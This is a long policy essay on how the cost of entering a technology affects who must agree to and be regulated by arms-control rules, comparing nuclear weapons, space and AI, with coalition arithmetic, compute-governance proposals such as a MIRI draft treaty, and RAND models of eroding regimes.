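# How the cost of entering a technology shapes who is regulated and how rules are enforced: nuclear weapons, space and AI

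## What entry costs are and whom they bring into regulation

The entry cost of a technology is everything an actor must spend or obtain to acquire it: money, materials, equipment, skill and time. Writers on arms control and technology policy care about it because it helps determine how many states, firms or groups can have a dangerous technology, and so how many an agreement has to bind. Nuclear weapons are the usual example. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures in labour markets and in artificial intelligence (AI), argues that coordination on nuclear weapons was possible because they took billions of dollars and years to develop, so few actors had them. By contrast, it describes AI as having low and falling entry barriers and many more actors to coordinate.

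The claim sounds close to obvious. But it runs several steps together, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

### The parts of an entry cost

The main barrier to entering a technology is often a scarce input, something every entrant needs and few can supply, rather than the financial cost people usually quote. A rich state that wants a nuclear bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and almost nobody will sell it either. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no real counterpart to these materials. The nearest is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems.

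Compute depends on equipment that few firms can make. TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from a single company, ASML. Entry also takes skill and time. In *The Closing Window*, a case for keeping the option to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) says that still relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the most capable systems, and that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. A government that decided today to make its own AI chips could raise the money long before it could get a factory running.

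Developing a technology first costs more than copying it, because the first developer also pays for the dead ends. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that after 1945 some American policymakers expected to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons indefinitely. The Soviet Union, helped by spying, tested its own in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion from that episode: even with the security of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, an AI project's key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) bases its economic framework on the gap between the costs of first and later entry. After one developer has shown that an AI capability is possible, later developers can usually match it for less because they have better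 chips, more efficient algorithms and more shared know-how.

Developing a technology also costs more than stealing it, but the difference depends on what is stolen. A stolen bomb design saves skill and time, but the thief still needs plutonium, whereas a stolen AI model is already complete. According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, and the trained parameters of the top freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte. How expensive AI is to enter therefore depends on whether the entrant is the first developer, a later one, or someone with a copy.

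### From cost to rules, link by link

A capable actor is a state, firm or group that could acquire a capability if it chose to, and an entrant is a capable actor that does. For nuclear weapons, capable actors far outnumber entrants. President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer writes that dozens of states could build or acquire them and that ten have done so. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal, which leaves the nine nuclear-armed states that Allison and Herzog (2025) count today.

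The first step in the causal claim is that a high entry cost limits the number of capable actors. This assumes that actors cannot cheaply avoid any part of the cost, for example through theft or a generous ally. It also assumes that the cost is high relative to the actors' means, since a sum that rules out a terrorist group may be a negligible share of a state's defence budget. Capable actors may still choose not to enter. In Sytsma's framework, each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. A state that sees no use for a nuclear weapon therefore stays out even if it could afford one, while a fall in cost draws in actors for whom the capability was almost worth acquiring before.

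The number of capable actors affects the number of necessary parties, meaning actors whose refusal would defeat the purpose of an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts at arms control from antiquity onwards and concludes that an agreement is more feasible when it needs fewer countries. According to the paper, the number can be small either because a few states hold most military power, as in the Cold War, or because only a few have access to the technology, as with nuclear weapons, long-range ballistic missiles and weapons in space. The treaties between Washington and Moscow had complicated rules, which usually make an agreement less feasible, but only two governments had to accept them.

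Agreement is much harder to reach and keep when many governments are involved, partly because each one brings its own demands to the bargaining. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that agreements are harder to hold together when many actors can get the technology and one defection gives the others an incentive to defect.

Still, not every actor that could acquire a technology must agree to the rules, because others can sometimes contain one that stays outside. Barnett thinks an agreement to restrain AI could start with the United States and China, each bringing in its allies, and that diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force might manage a small number of refusers. How many refusers an agreement can tolerate depends on its purpose. A ban meant to prevent even a single catastrophic use can tolerate very few, while a treaty to cap the size of two arsenals doesn't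 need most other countries to join.

Finally, both numbers affect what an enforcer can watch. An inspectorate can hope to cover every suspect and plant if the suspects are few and the plants are large and expensive. This assumes that expensive things are conspicuous and cheap things are not, but Vermeer's comparison of earlier technologies counts against that. He finds that genetic engineering and encryption software both have low barriers to entry, yet only genetic engineering depends on physical things that authorities can control.

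*The Tragedy of Productivity* scores verification separately from entry barriers and calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because it takes place in software. That seems too strong for the expensive part of the work. Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centres, which are hard to hide. The description fits copies of a finished model much better, because he considers proving to another state that every copy is gone an unsolved problem.

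### Who must agree, who signs, who obeys

The numbers of necessary parties, signatories and regulated entities are easy to confuse. A regulated entity is a state, firm or person that has a duty which someone enforces against it.

Suppose there were a powder that let anyone who scattered it take a neighbour's rain. Making it requires a catalyst that only ten firms refine, all in two countries, but anyone who has the catalyst can make the powder in a shed. An agreement to control the powder has two necessary parties, because the refiners in either country could supply the whole world if that country stayed out. Another 98 countries join to get a say in the rules and early warning of missing shipments, which brings the number of signatories to 100, but the powder would be no easier to get if half of those 98 stayed out. The regulated entities are the ten refiners, which must hold a licence,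 record every sale and admit inspectors.

Now suppose a chemist learns to make the catalyst from common ore. The agreement may keep its 100 signatories for years, but the necessary parties will grow to include every country with a chemical industry, and the regulated entities will number in the thousands, unless governments stop trying to control the catalyst and police the scattering instead.

Real agreements show the same spread. In the START treaties on American and Russian strategic arsenals, the three numbers were equal because the same two states had to agree, signed the treaties and carried the duties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares these treaties with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has 178 members, and the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, which has 193. The IAEA's constitution reflects differences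 in its members' importance by giving 13 of the 35 seats on its board to states with advanced nuclear technology.

A treaty can also have many signatories and still lack a necessary party. Many states have signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reported that it still lacked the ratifications it needs to enter into force.

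### Where enforcement takes hold

Governments can enforce a rule at the source or at the point of use. Control at the source applies to the supply of a scarce input or the making of the technology. Control at the point of use applies to the technology's users, or to the other things they need to do harm with it. In the rain example, inspecting refiners is control at the source, and arresting people who scatter powder is control at the point of use. The choice largely determines how many entities are regulated, because there are usually fewer suppliers than users.

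Licences work in either place. A government can require one to make the scarce input or to operate the finished product.

Inspections work best where there is a site to visit. The standard example is the IAEA's safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. START I went further and let each side keep inspectors around the clock at some of the other's facilities. The convention banning biological weapons has no inspections, and Wasil and colleagues report that, as a result, the Soviet Union ran a secret programme until defectors exposed it.

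Export controls restrict a technology at its source, and they work better on objects than on knowledge. Vermeer recounts how American controls on encryption failed to stop the spread of algorithms and software. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate their controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus, so a single member can block an update to the control lists. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has done so. Sytsma expects export controls on AI to delay its spread for only a limited time, after which enforcement would have to move to the inputs needed to turn a capability into a harm. For a pathogen designed with AI, those inputs would include laboratory supplies.

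Liability, the duty to pay for damage, usually falls on whoever operates the technology. According to Hatz's summary, nuclear liability law often directs all claims to the plant's operator, caps the amount, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Liability can only deter someone who has money and whom a court can reach, so it is much more useful for regulating firms than foreign governments.

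Sanctions can punish breaches within a state or between states, where they are often the strongest measure short of force. The IAEA cannot penalise anyone. It reports to its board, which can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can restrict trade, ban travel or freeze assets, but each member state has to carry out these measures itself. Iran went through this sequence after an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear programme in 2002. Years of sanctions led to a deal in 2015, but the United States left it in 2018, and no higher authority could hold either government to its commitments.

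### Why nuclear weapons, space and AI

Nuclear weapons, space and AI are worth comparing because all three have civilian and military uses but their entry costs have different histories. Nuclear weapons remained costly and depend on a material that inspectors can count. They also have the longest record of enforcement. Baker finds over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War, against two major ones in all other fields of arms control. Space began with two superpowers and a treaty, and launch prices later fell. People still dispute whether the cost of entering AI is rising or falling, because the answer depends on whether entry means training a leading model or matching last year's. Three cases can't isolate the effect of cost, because much else differs between them, but they can show whether the links from entry cost to who is regulated and how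 rules are enforced hold outside the example that suggested them.

Most writing on the subject compares only nuclear weapons and AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw explicitly on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and sorted them into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. These works repeatedly note that AI is software, that it changes quickly, that private companies lead it, that outsiders find it hard to monitor, and that there is no shared sense of danger comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Some works that propose controlling chips as the nuclear regime controls uranium concede that chips give off no radiation to detect, and that the nuclear field has no equivalent to publishing a trained model.

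Hatz's main finding is that the analogy remains useful despite these differences. Analysts can rework nuclear concepts, such as deterrence, for AI. The analogy also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. And it makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed similar ones. Hatz also repeats two cautions from the literature on the analogy, that we can't know what would have happened under different choices and that nuclear weapons are only one case.

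This is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, but it doesn't cover the claim about entry costs. The argument that scarcity made nuclear control work, and that scarce chips could do the same for AI, holds only if the same mechanism operates in both cases. The selection of works also limits the defence, because Hatz left out pieces that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. As a result, much of the short, sceptical commentary is not among the 43 works.

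### Where the positions part

There are three positions in the argument over entry costs. The first is that governments should regulate the few actors who can enter, and should control the input they all need while it is still scarce. The second is that such control fails as costs fall, so governments should use the time it gives them to prepare to enforce rules where the technology is used. The third is that cost matters less, and that agreements depend mainly on whether states want the weapon and can see what their rivals are doing.

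They disagree on questions of fact. One is whether only nine states have nuclear weapons because the weapons were hard to get or because most governments that could have built them didn't want them. Another is how long a scarce input stays scarce once many buyers have a reason to find a substitute. They also disagree on whether a technology becomes harder to detect when entry becomes cheap, and on whether, if a few actors always stay ahead, it is enough to regulate those leaders or the danger comes from anyone who can afford what the leaders had a few years earlier.

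## The case for binding the few who can enter and controlling the scarce input

On the first view, governments should act while few actors can enter a technology, because fewer then have to agree. Supporters of this view can build on Scharre and Lamberth, who sort the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want the restraint. They weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they find it, and their wish to keep it against their wish to deny it to their enemies. Feasibility requires a clear line between what an agreement permits and what it forbids, states that are able to comply, some way for them to check whether others comply, and not too many states whose cooperation is essential.

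A high entry cost reduces the number of states that an agreement must cover, and often makes their activities easier to see. Scharre and Lamberth find that agreements on destabilising weapons, such as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, worked at least for a time, particularly where few countries had to cooperate.

A body of theory explains why agreement is easier when few parties are involved, but small numbers don't guarantee it. Washington and Moscow never concluded a treaty limiting anti-satellite weapons, even when they were the only two states that had them.

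### Why numbers matter

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson studied goods that everyone in a group enjoys, whether or not they helped pay for them. One member of a small group may benefit enough to pay for the good alone. In a large group, each member's share of the benefit is usually less than the cost of contributing, and nobody notices who didn't contribute.

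The political scientist Kenneth Oye applied the point to governments in 1985. As more governments take part, negotiating and gathering information take more effort, and at least one government is more likely to defect for reasons of its own. Punishing a defector also gets harder, because a state that responds by dropping its own restraint hurts every state that complied.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, set out a test for treaties in 1994. No world government makes states keep their promises, so a treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

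Suppose an actor that restrains itself loses 2.5 units and gives every actor, including itself, a benefit of 1. If only one actor does this, it loses 2.5 and gains 1. If two do, each loses 2.5 and gains 2, which still isn't worth it. If three do, each gains 3 and comes out 0.5 ahead. If one of the three then left, the other two would be better off giving up as well, and the one that left would end up with nothing instead of 0.5, so it stays.

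In a coalition of four, each member gains 4 from the group's restraint and gives up 2.5 by restraining itself, for a net gain of 1.5. A member that leaves gives up nothing and still gains 3 from the restraint of the other three. So it leaves, and the coalition falls back to three.

That reasoning does not depend on how many actors there are. If there are three, the stable coalition includes everyone and secures all of the possible gain. If there are 30, the stable coalition still has three members. Each of the 30 actors then gets a benefit of 3, which makes 90, and the three members give up 7.5 in total, so the total gain is 82.5. If all 30 had restrained themselves, the total gain would have been 825, so the treaty secures a tenth of what was possible. Each of the 27 outsiders gains six times as much as each member.

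The ratio of cost to benefit determines the size of the stable coalition. If restraint cost 29.5 instead of 2.5, a coalition of all 30 would hold, because if one member left, the rest would lose more from restraint than they gained. But each member of the full coalition would gain only 0.5. In a model like this one, large coalitions hold when there is little to gain from them, which is the gloomy part of Barrett's result.

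Control of a scarce input can give actors a reason to join a coalition and stay in it. An actor that leaves a coalition of four or more saves the 2.5 and loses the benefit of its own restraint, which is 1, so it gains 1.5 by leaving. If the members also control an input worth more than 1.5 to each actor, and refuse to supply anyone outside, every actor does better inside the coalition, so all 30 join. Barrett argued that trade restrictions did something similar for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Control of the input therefore gives a small group a way to bring in a large one, which connects the two halves of the first position. It works only while outsiders can't get the input, or a decent substitute, elsewhere.

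For some dangers, one defector is enough for disaster. Barrett's arithmetic does not cover these cases, because it also assumes that every extra bit of restraint helps. Suppose each actor has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is then 90% with two actors, 60% with ten and 8% with 50. For 50 actors to have a 90% chance of all complying, each would have to be 99.8% reliable.

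The assumption of independence makes large groups look somewhat less reliable than they may be, since actors facing the same pressures tend to comply or defect together. But the calculation also makes small groups look too reliable, because it covers only one round. If each actor has a 0.95 chance of complying in a given year, two actors will both comply for ten years only 36% of the time. So if the danger is of this kind, having few parties isn't enough, and someone has to catch defectors early.

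Large groups sometimes manage shared resources well. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users ran themselves, some for centuries. These users had monitors who answered to them and penalties that rose with the seriousness of the offence, which addresses part of Oye's worry about punishment. But they also had clear boundaries on who could use the resource. A technology that anyone can acquire has no such boundary, so Ostrom's cases are less reassuring about cheap technologies than they first seem.

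### What makes compute controllable

For AI, holders of this position want to control compute. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that people can copy, share and steal the other main inputs, data and algorithms, fairly easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and co-authors, 2024) makes the standard case for controlling compute, claiming that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

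To enforce a rule, a regulator first has to find the people it applies to. Barnett's point that large data centres are hard to hide holds only down to a certain size. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure the size of sites in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. They consider sites with more than 100,000 of these hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Compute is therefore much easier to detect at the scale of a leading training run than at the scale of a small company.

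A good is excludable if a supplier can stop someone from having it. An enforcer needs this property because refusing to sell only works if the refused buyer goes without. Unsold chips have it because they are physical objects, and a chip in one data centre can't also be in another. Someone who steals an algorithm, by contrast, leaves the owner with a copy and can pass on as many more as they like. Chips already in use are a separate problem, because an enforcer would have to find them.

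Scharre and Lamberth say an agreement needs a clear line. Soldiers could understand "no gas", but "no AI" is unclear because people disagree about what counts as AI. A compute limit is clearer because it is a number. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer compute limits to tests of what a model can do, partly because such tests miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. A compute limit also lets an enforcer step in before anyone has trained the dangerous model. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered other measures, such as how fast chips read memory or exchange data, but judged them too complicated and variable to serve as a clear trigger.

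The compute threshold is still a proxy for danger. Better algorithms get the same performance from less compute, and Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. They suggest that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. That seems workable as long as the threshold stays well above what ordinary firms own, but each revision brings more firms under the rule.

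Finally, a concentrated supply chain gives an enforcer few places to watch. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines is the best-known case. Scher and colleagues add that two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that probably only two or three plants can run the process that makes most AI chips. The United States has already used this concentration in its export controls on chips.

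Enriched uranium has roughly the same properties, which is why people often compare it to AI chips. In both cases, the properties describe the industry as it is now. An enforcer needs all four at once, because it can't count chips that it can't find.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues made their estimates for a treaty that they have drafted in full. They work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) to threaten human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. In their view one breach anywhere could be fatal, so the second calculation applies, in which a single defector is enough.

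The United States and China would have to join. They would form the first Executive Council, which would make new decisions by consensus. Either could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. Scher and colleagues want every country covered eventually but, like Barnett, they would therefore start with these two and rely on them to bring in or contain the rest.

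Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments don't recognise it as a state. Proponents of controls would copy the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The main limits apply to the compute in a training run:

| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
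| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception for something it considers safe, such as medical technology |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned, with the same exceptions |

The upper limit on training compute is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, used about three times that amount, and by the team's count between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit in mid-2025. The team set it low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because they expect better algorithms to make future models trained at the limit more capable than today's.

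Better algorithms are also why the draft restricts research. On past trends, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP would match today's run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years, and developers could reach the forbidden capability without crossing the upper limit. The treaty would let its technical body ban or supervise work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it. Their precedent is the 1946 American law that treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, whoever came up with it.

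To verify all this, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. They could reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years of continuous running to reach the upper limit, so cheating with a cluster small enough to stay undeclared would be slow. Inspectors at the declared sites would use cameras and measure power and network traffic, and they could rerun a sample of the declared work. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. To monitor research, the team would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistle-blowers. It thinks this can work because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

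Countries that did not join would, by default, get no AI chips and no machines for making them, while members could keep making and using chips under supervision. The team presents this access as a reason to join, which is how the withheld input works in Barrett's model. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, unless members chose to block that too. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work.

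Two governments could start the scheme in the draft, but it would regulate many more organisations. A university or a medium-sized firm can afford half a million dollars' worth of chips, and every organisation above that line would face inspections. This could still work, since tax authorities and food inspectors oversee far more, but it weakens the idea that a high entry cost keeps enforcement small.

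A second limitation is timing. The treaty controls the training of new models much more tightly than the use of existing ones, because controls on use would be more invasive. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing systems wouldn't obviously speed up the development of superintelligence much. Once running a model can do that, governments would have to supervise the use of AI as well as its training, which they say might become very expensive or even impossible.

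Al Ramiah and colleagues would rely more on hardware. Their "Compute Pause Button" would build limits on computation into chips, require licences for chips to run, and keep a global register of who has them. This would spare inspectors some work, but Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the hardware changes in particular aren't ready to use.

### Three ways for the few to govern

The MIRI draft is one of several ways a small group of powers could use control of an input. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three kinds of international regime, which differ in whose consent they require.

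Under a non-proliferation regime, a few powers keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, and stop it from spreading. In return, they share some of the benefits with everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the model. This is the easiest regime to set up, because suppliers can restrict exports without buyers' consent, and one supplier with enough leverage can sometimes do it alone. It also suits powerful states because it protects their lead. A breach matters less too, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

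But non-proliferation doesn't restrain the few developers who remain. Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation would be enough if the temptation to take risks faded as AI improved, as it did for nuclear weapons once each superpower could be sure of striking back and extra warheads added little. If the temptation never fades, there will be fewer developers, but they will take the same risks. In the second calculation, non-proliferation only cuts the number of actors from 50 to two.

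The second regime also binds the leaders, through limits that others can verify. States might enforce the limits themselves, or an international body might have the power to block large training runs. The MIRI draft proposes a regime of this kind. Inspectors have to find a breach early enough for other states to stop it before it shifts the balance of power, and each major power will consider where it would stand if the arrangement collapsed. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that great powers haven't submitted to monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's. The START treaties are a partial exception, since both superpowers let inspectors into sensitive sites, but those inspectors counted missiles and didn't have to judge what scientists were working on.

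The third regime is an international monopoly, in which a single body develops the technology and nobody else may. The idea comes from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American report of 1946 that preceded the Baruch Plan. It concluded that inspection alone could never give security while nations competed, and proposed international control of uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. For AI, the body would control the supply of advanced chips. Inspection would be easier than in the second regime, because any large training run outside the body would be a breach and inspectors wouldn't have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones. If the body got far enough ahead, others might not try to catch up. The obvious danger is that some state, or the body's own staff, would take control of it. As a safeguard, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting its data centres somewhere that any major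 power could destroy them.

They also consider a fourth outcome, in which one state or firm pulls so far ahead that it dominates everyone. They don't recommend this outcome, which would require no agreement, but they consider it fairly likely. They think it is too soon to say which of the three negotiated regimes is most feasible for AI.

They reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is a problem for anyone who wants the leaders to bind themselves. The apparent exceptions are weak. States gave up biological weapons in 1972, but the major powers already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to them as a deterrent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned the deployment of nuclear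 weapons in orbit, which few people thought militarily useful, and did not restrict development. The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited a technology that barely worked, and the United States withdrew once it started to look viable.

The finding is weaker than it might appear, because nearly every weapon has some substitute if one looks hard enough. Scharre and Lamberth note that poison gas is valuable in battle, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, and that most states have stopped using it anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues could answer that explosives do much the same job. Since a similar answer is available for nearly any weapon, it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. Still, a treaty to halt the most capable AI would require the two leading powers to do something that neither has clearly done before.

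Scher and colleagues have precedents for limits below what states already possess. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and START I made both sides retire thousands of warheads. But both treaties let countries keep some of the weapons they limited. Their better reply is that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone wouldn't think of it as a weapon they were giving up. That may be right, but it is an argument about whether governments would want superintelligence. A high entry cost can reduce the number of governments that have to be convinced of the danger, but it doesn't help convince them.

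### Rivals inside, outsiders at the door

The few states that can enter a technology often have the most to fear from each other. In 1991 the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that worry about a rival's relative gains blocks cooperation most when there are only two states, and less as the number grows. This runs against the theory of small groups. Two parties can negotiate most easily, but each has only one rival to compare itself with, so any term that helps one more looks like a defeat for the other.

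Supporters of the first position reply that Cold War treaties worked between enemies. According to Scharre and Lamberth, states keep to an agreement because they can see what the other side is doing and fear that it will respond in kind to a violation, while the agreement's legal force matters little. The MIRI draft follows this logic by letting the two powers run their own intelligence operations alongside the inspections, so neither would have to rely on the other's word or on the technical body.

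Emery-Xu and colleagues add that rivals may be readier to accept limits while none of them knows who will win, since each might turn out to be the loser. Once one has a clear lead, it is hard to find anything to offer it in exchange for accepting limits. This is a reason to negotiate early, but it also means the opportunity can pass before the cost of entry has fallen.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out a gap in the reply, which is that fear of retaliation works only if the victim can still retaliate. If one breach could give a state a decisive advantage, others would have no later chance to punish it. Stopping the breach would then depend on how early others can detect it and whether they are willing to act.

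To outsiders, an agreement among the few to control an input looks like a cartel, much as the Baruch Plan did to the Soviet Union. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect pressure from inside the group, because firms want to sell to the excluded countries and governments overlook violations by friendly states. This pressure grows as the danger recedes. After the Cold War, for example, Western governments replaced their strict committee on exports to the communist bloc with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement.

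One answer is to offer the outsiders something in return. Non-nuclear states get help with civilian nuclear power, and the holders of advanced AI could let everyone use it over the internet without handing over the models. Another is to accept the same limits as everyone else. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China couldn't train above the threshold either. This removes the most familiar grievance against the nuclear regime, that five recognised powers may keep weapons the treaty denies to the rest. But only the United States and China would begin with a veto. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that a non-proliferation regime for AI probably can't avoid dividing the world into haves and have-nots.

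Compensating outsiders for going without the input works best when they can still enjoy its benefits. A country can take electricity from a reactor without enriching uranium, but it is much less clear that it can have a modern economy without advanced chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that if ordinary industry needs the same chips as dangerous AI, a regime restricting access to them would be difficult or impossible to build. Outsiders may not trust the offer anyway, since whoever supplies a service can also cut it off. Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that countries cut off from a vital technology redouble their efforts to make their own. A government that uses its control of chips too freely may therefore lose some of that control.

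## The case that control at the source fails as costs fall

On the second view, control at the source weakens as entry gets cheaper, even if the government uses it sparingly and nobody breaks the rules. In the coalition arithmetic above, withholding an input from outsiders kept all 30 actors in the coalition. If a substitute gets a little cheaper for outsiders to make or buy each year, membership eventually stops being worth the cost, and the coalition shrinks back to three.

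Sytsma, who works at the American research institute RAND, has modelled this process for AI.

### How a falling price wears down a regime

The model starts once someone has demonstrated a capability with the most advanced AI systems of the time. As the price of matching it falls, more actors find it worth acquiring.

The regime, meaning the rules and the people who enforce them, tolerates a certain number of actors having the capability. As more actors want it, the enforcers have to restrain more of them, so their burden grows even if the policy stays the same. That burden may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain.

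Sytsma concludes that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The conditions, inferred here from the steps of the model and not in Sytsma's own wording, appear to be that the price keeps falling, that enough actors want the capability at the lower price, and that the cost of restraining them outgrows the enforcer's means. Governments can act on the price, for example through export controls or rules on renting computing power, and they can find cheaper ways to enforce. They have much less influence over how many actors would want a dangerous capability if it were cheap, though if very few would, the regime could survive a collapse in the price.

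### How much time a control buys

A calculation with illustrative numbers, which are not RAND's, shows how fast a regime could fail. Suppose ten actors want a capability at its initial price. Each year the price falls by two-thirds and the number of actors who want the capability triples. The regime tolerates ten actors and can restrain 100 more, so it fails when more than 110 want the capability. After t years the number is 10 × 3^t, which reaches 110 when t = ln 11 / ln 3, or about 2.2 years.

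If the price falls by a factor of three each year, a control that triples it causes a delay of one year, because the price takes that long to return to where it started. In general, if the price falls by a factor of g each year, multiplying it by m causes a delay of ln m / ln g years. When g is three, doubling the price causes a delay of about seven and a half months, and multiplying it by ten causes a delay of a little over two years.

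Other changes to the regime buy different amounts of time:

| Change to the regime | It fails after |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 years |
| Enforcer can restrain 200 actors instead of 100 | 2.8 years |
| Control triples the price once | 3.2 years |
| Control slows the fall, so the price halves each year and demand doubles | 3.5 years |
| Cost of enforcement grows with the square root of the number restrained | 6.3 years |

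The last row assumes that restraining 100 actors costs only ten times as much as restraining one. A budget that would otherwise cover 100 actors then covers 10,000. Sytsma therefore recommends investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors. Inspecting users in person requires another visit for each new user, whereas software that screens customers renting computing power from a cloud provider may be expensive to write but costs little to run on one more customer.

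The example may overstate how hopeless enforcement is, because it assumes that the number of interested actors keeps tripling. If only 80 actors would ever want the capability, the regime could restrain the 70 it doesn't tolerate and would never fail. But the example also assumes that a control raises the price equally for everyone, which makes enforcement look easier than it is.

### Whom a higher price stops

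A higher price changes the decision only for actors to whom the capability is worth about what it costs. A group that values a capability at 50 times its price will still want it after the price triples. Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a more capable one, is a related case. Developers can make it more expensive or the resulting copy worse, but RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy.

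Users can also switch to a different source. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how they choose between channels that society can monitor and those it can't. Changing the relative cost of access can steer people towards the monitored channels, have little effect, or speed up uncontrolled spread. Suppose a government makes it expensive to rent a model over the internet from a company that watches for misuse. Some customers will switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the company will no longer see what they do.

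That alternative already exists. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* says the Chinese company Z.ai released what it calls a frontier-class model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify or sell it, provided they keep the copyright notice. Anyone with the hardware to run that model could then use it without paying to develop their own. A column in The Indian Express, *Don’t bet on an AI trickle-down*, says such models have strong commercial appeal for India and much of the world just as American models become harder to get.

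The effect of a control on one supplier depends on what other suppliers have. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for every customer. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, the security specialist Alex Stamos defended an open letter against the order. He thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding software flaws, but that models of its class were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting them. If he is right, people who lost access to Anthropic's models could still get the capability elsewhere.

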